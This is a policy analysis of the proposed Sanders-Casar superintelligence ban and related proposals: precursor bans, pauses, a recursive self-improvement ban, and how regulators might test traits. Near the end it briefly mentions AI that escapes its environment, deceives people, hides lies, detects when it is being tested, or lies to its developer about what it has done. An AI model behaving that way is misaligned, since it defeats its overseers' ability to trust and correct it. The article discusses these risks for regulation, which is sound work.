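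| Precursors | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy AI with any one of six traits | ControlAI's bans on AI that improves AI or escapes its environment |
| Pause | Advanced development stops until a new department has written safety rules | Aguirre's pause above 10^27 FLOP; MIRI's prohibition above 10^24 |
| Approval | Plans submitted before development; approval before public deployment | ControlAI's training licence; Aguirre's rules for RT-3 |
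| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases | ControlAI's criminal penalties; Aguirre's personal liability for executives |
| Other countries | The new department works with the State Department towards international bans | ControlAI's Phase 1; MIRI's treaty |
| End of the ban | None | The statement's two conditions; MIRI's three |

The last row shows the greatest departure from the plans, none of which would ban superintelligence for ever. A later Congress could repeal the Act's permanent ban, but researchers would have no agreed safety standard to work towards.

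Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argues in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a permanent ban by one country goes too far. He supports a federal AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps even for several years. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

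Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good reply to companies that would rather set their own pace, but it does not address competition from abroad. MIRI's own estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months supports the critics' objection. The Act would at least direct the government to seek agreements with other countries, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi.

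Some employees of the leading developers support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games.

### Whether it would outlaw today's AI

The ban on precursors has drawn the most specific criticism. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a precursor characteristic as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six listed traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others cover systems that hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify their own functions. Any one trait would make a system illegal, even if its developer only uses it internally.

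The sponsors said in their press release that current models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The magazine Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already develop. It also objects that criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk one knows about. A company that trained a larger model after its last one had proved good at hacking might therefore be guilty even if it hoped the new one would be harmless.

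Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. A program that only reads scans could indeed have none of the traits. But this does not answer Reason's point about general models, and the sponsors may not want to answer it. They want to act because companies already sell systems with these abilities. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes the aim as stopping companies from building machines that people cannot control.

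Reason therefore seems to describe the bill accurately, although people who think today's models are already too dangerous will not see that description as an objection. The bill differs from MIRI's treaty, which would let people keep using existing models. The bill's ban on possession could even apply to someone who had downloaded an open-weight model that was good at hacking. Governments can't recall those copies, so prosecutors would have to ignore most of the people who broke the law.

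### A ban on self-improvement alone

In November Casar made a narrower proposal, to ban recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on this alone should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract some Republicans. He would keep the ban until people had the situation under better control.

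Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had planned a similar measure in September. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reports that Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards existed. The act would be part of a wider bill to regulate the industry, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

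A ban on self-improvement targets the most likely route to superintelligence, and Congress could pass it without defining human-level intelligence. Because it is temporary, it is also closer to what the statement's signatories asked for. But it would still have to define self-improvement. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and, as Reason notes, never defines it. If the term covers only AI that improves itself with no human help, companies could avoid the ban by keeping a few engineers involved. If it covers any AI that speeds up AI research, every leading developer would already be violating the ban. A useful definition would have to fall somewhere in between. ControlAI proposes banning AI from playing "a major role", but that phrase needs a definition too.

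### Where the bills stand

Neither of the American bans had become law by early December 2026. Cappelletti thought the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the time this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

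Sanders's bill is for now the most complete attempt to put a ban into American law, but it is also partly a campaign document, useful to him even if it does not pass. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives see it as a priority for possible Democratic presidential candidates as well as for Congress, and quotes Sanders as saying that candidates have "got to start talking about it now". Axios saw the announcement as a sign that Sanders believes voters want much more aggressive policy on AI.

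The bill keeps the plans' prohibition, the idea of banning precursors, and approval before deployment. ControlAI's campaign page gives automated AI research and hacking as examples of precursors, and both are on the bill's list, though this doesn't prove that the sponsors took them from ControlAI. The bill omits the plans' conditions for ending a ban and MIRI's protection for existing models.

### What the new department would have to work out

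The Act would leave the safety rules to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would have a board of scientific and technical advisers. The department would need a way to test whether a model exceeds human ability, a problem nobody has solved. The precursor traits are easier to test for, but none has a settled threshold.

| Trait | What regulators could start from | What they would still have to decide |
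|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI research | METR's assessment of Anthropic | How large a speed-up is "great" |
| Hacking | AISI's timed exercises | How hard an exercise a legal model may solve |
| Help with weapons | Trials comparing novices with and without AI | How much help is too much |
| Deceiving people | Tests in which models lie or cheat | Whether a single lie is enough, and how to find lies that a model hides |
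| Modifying its own functions | Inspection of a model's weights and software | Whether rewriting its own instructions or tools counts |

If the department set the limit for research at twice the earlier speed, Anthropic could defend itself with METR's lowest estimate (1.1 times) and a prosecutor could cite the highest (2.9 times). On deception, the department would presumably want to let an AI bluff, which it must do to play poker well, but forbid it to lie to its developer about what it has done. Researchers would need tests that distinguish the two and still work when the model can detect that it is being tested.

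The pause gives the department some protection against slow research, because under the Act advanced development would stay illegal until the rules were ready. Khan objected that under OpenAI's proposed framework, by contrast, a duty would bind nobody until someone could measure it. The pause would give companies a strong reason to help write the rules, and the department would depend on those companies for much of its evidence. The department would also have to decide what a developer must show in a pre-development plan, when nobody can yet predict which abilities a new model will have.
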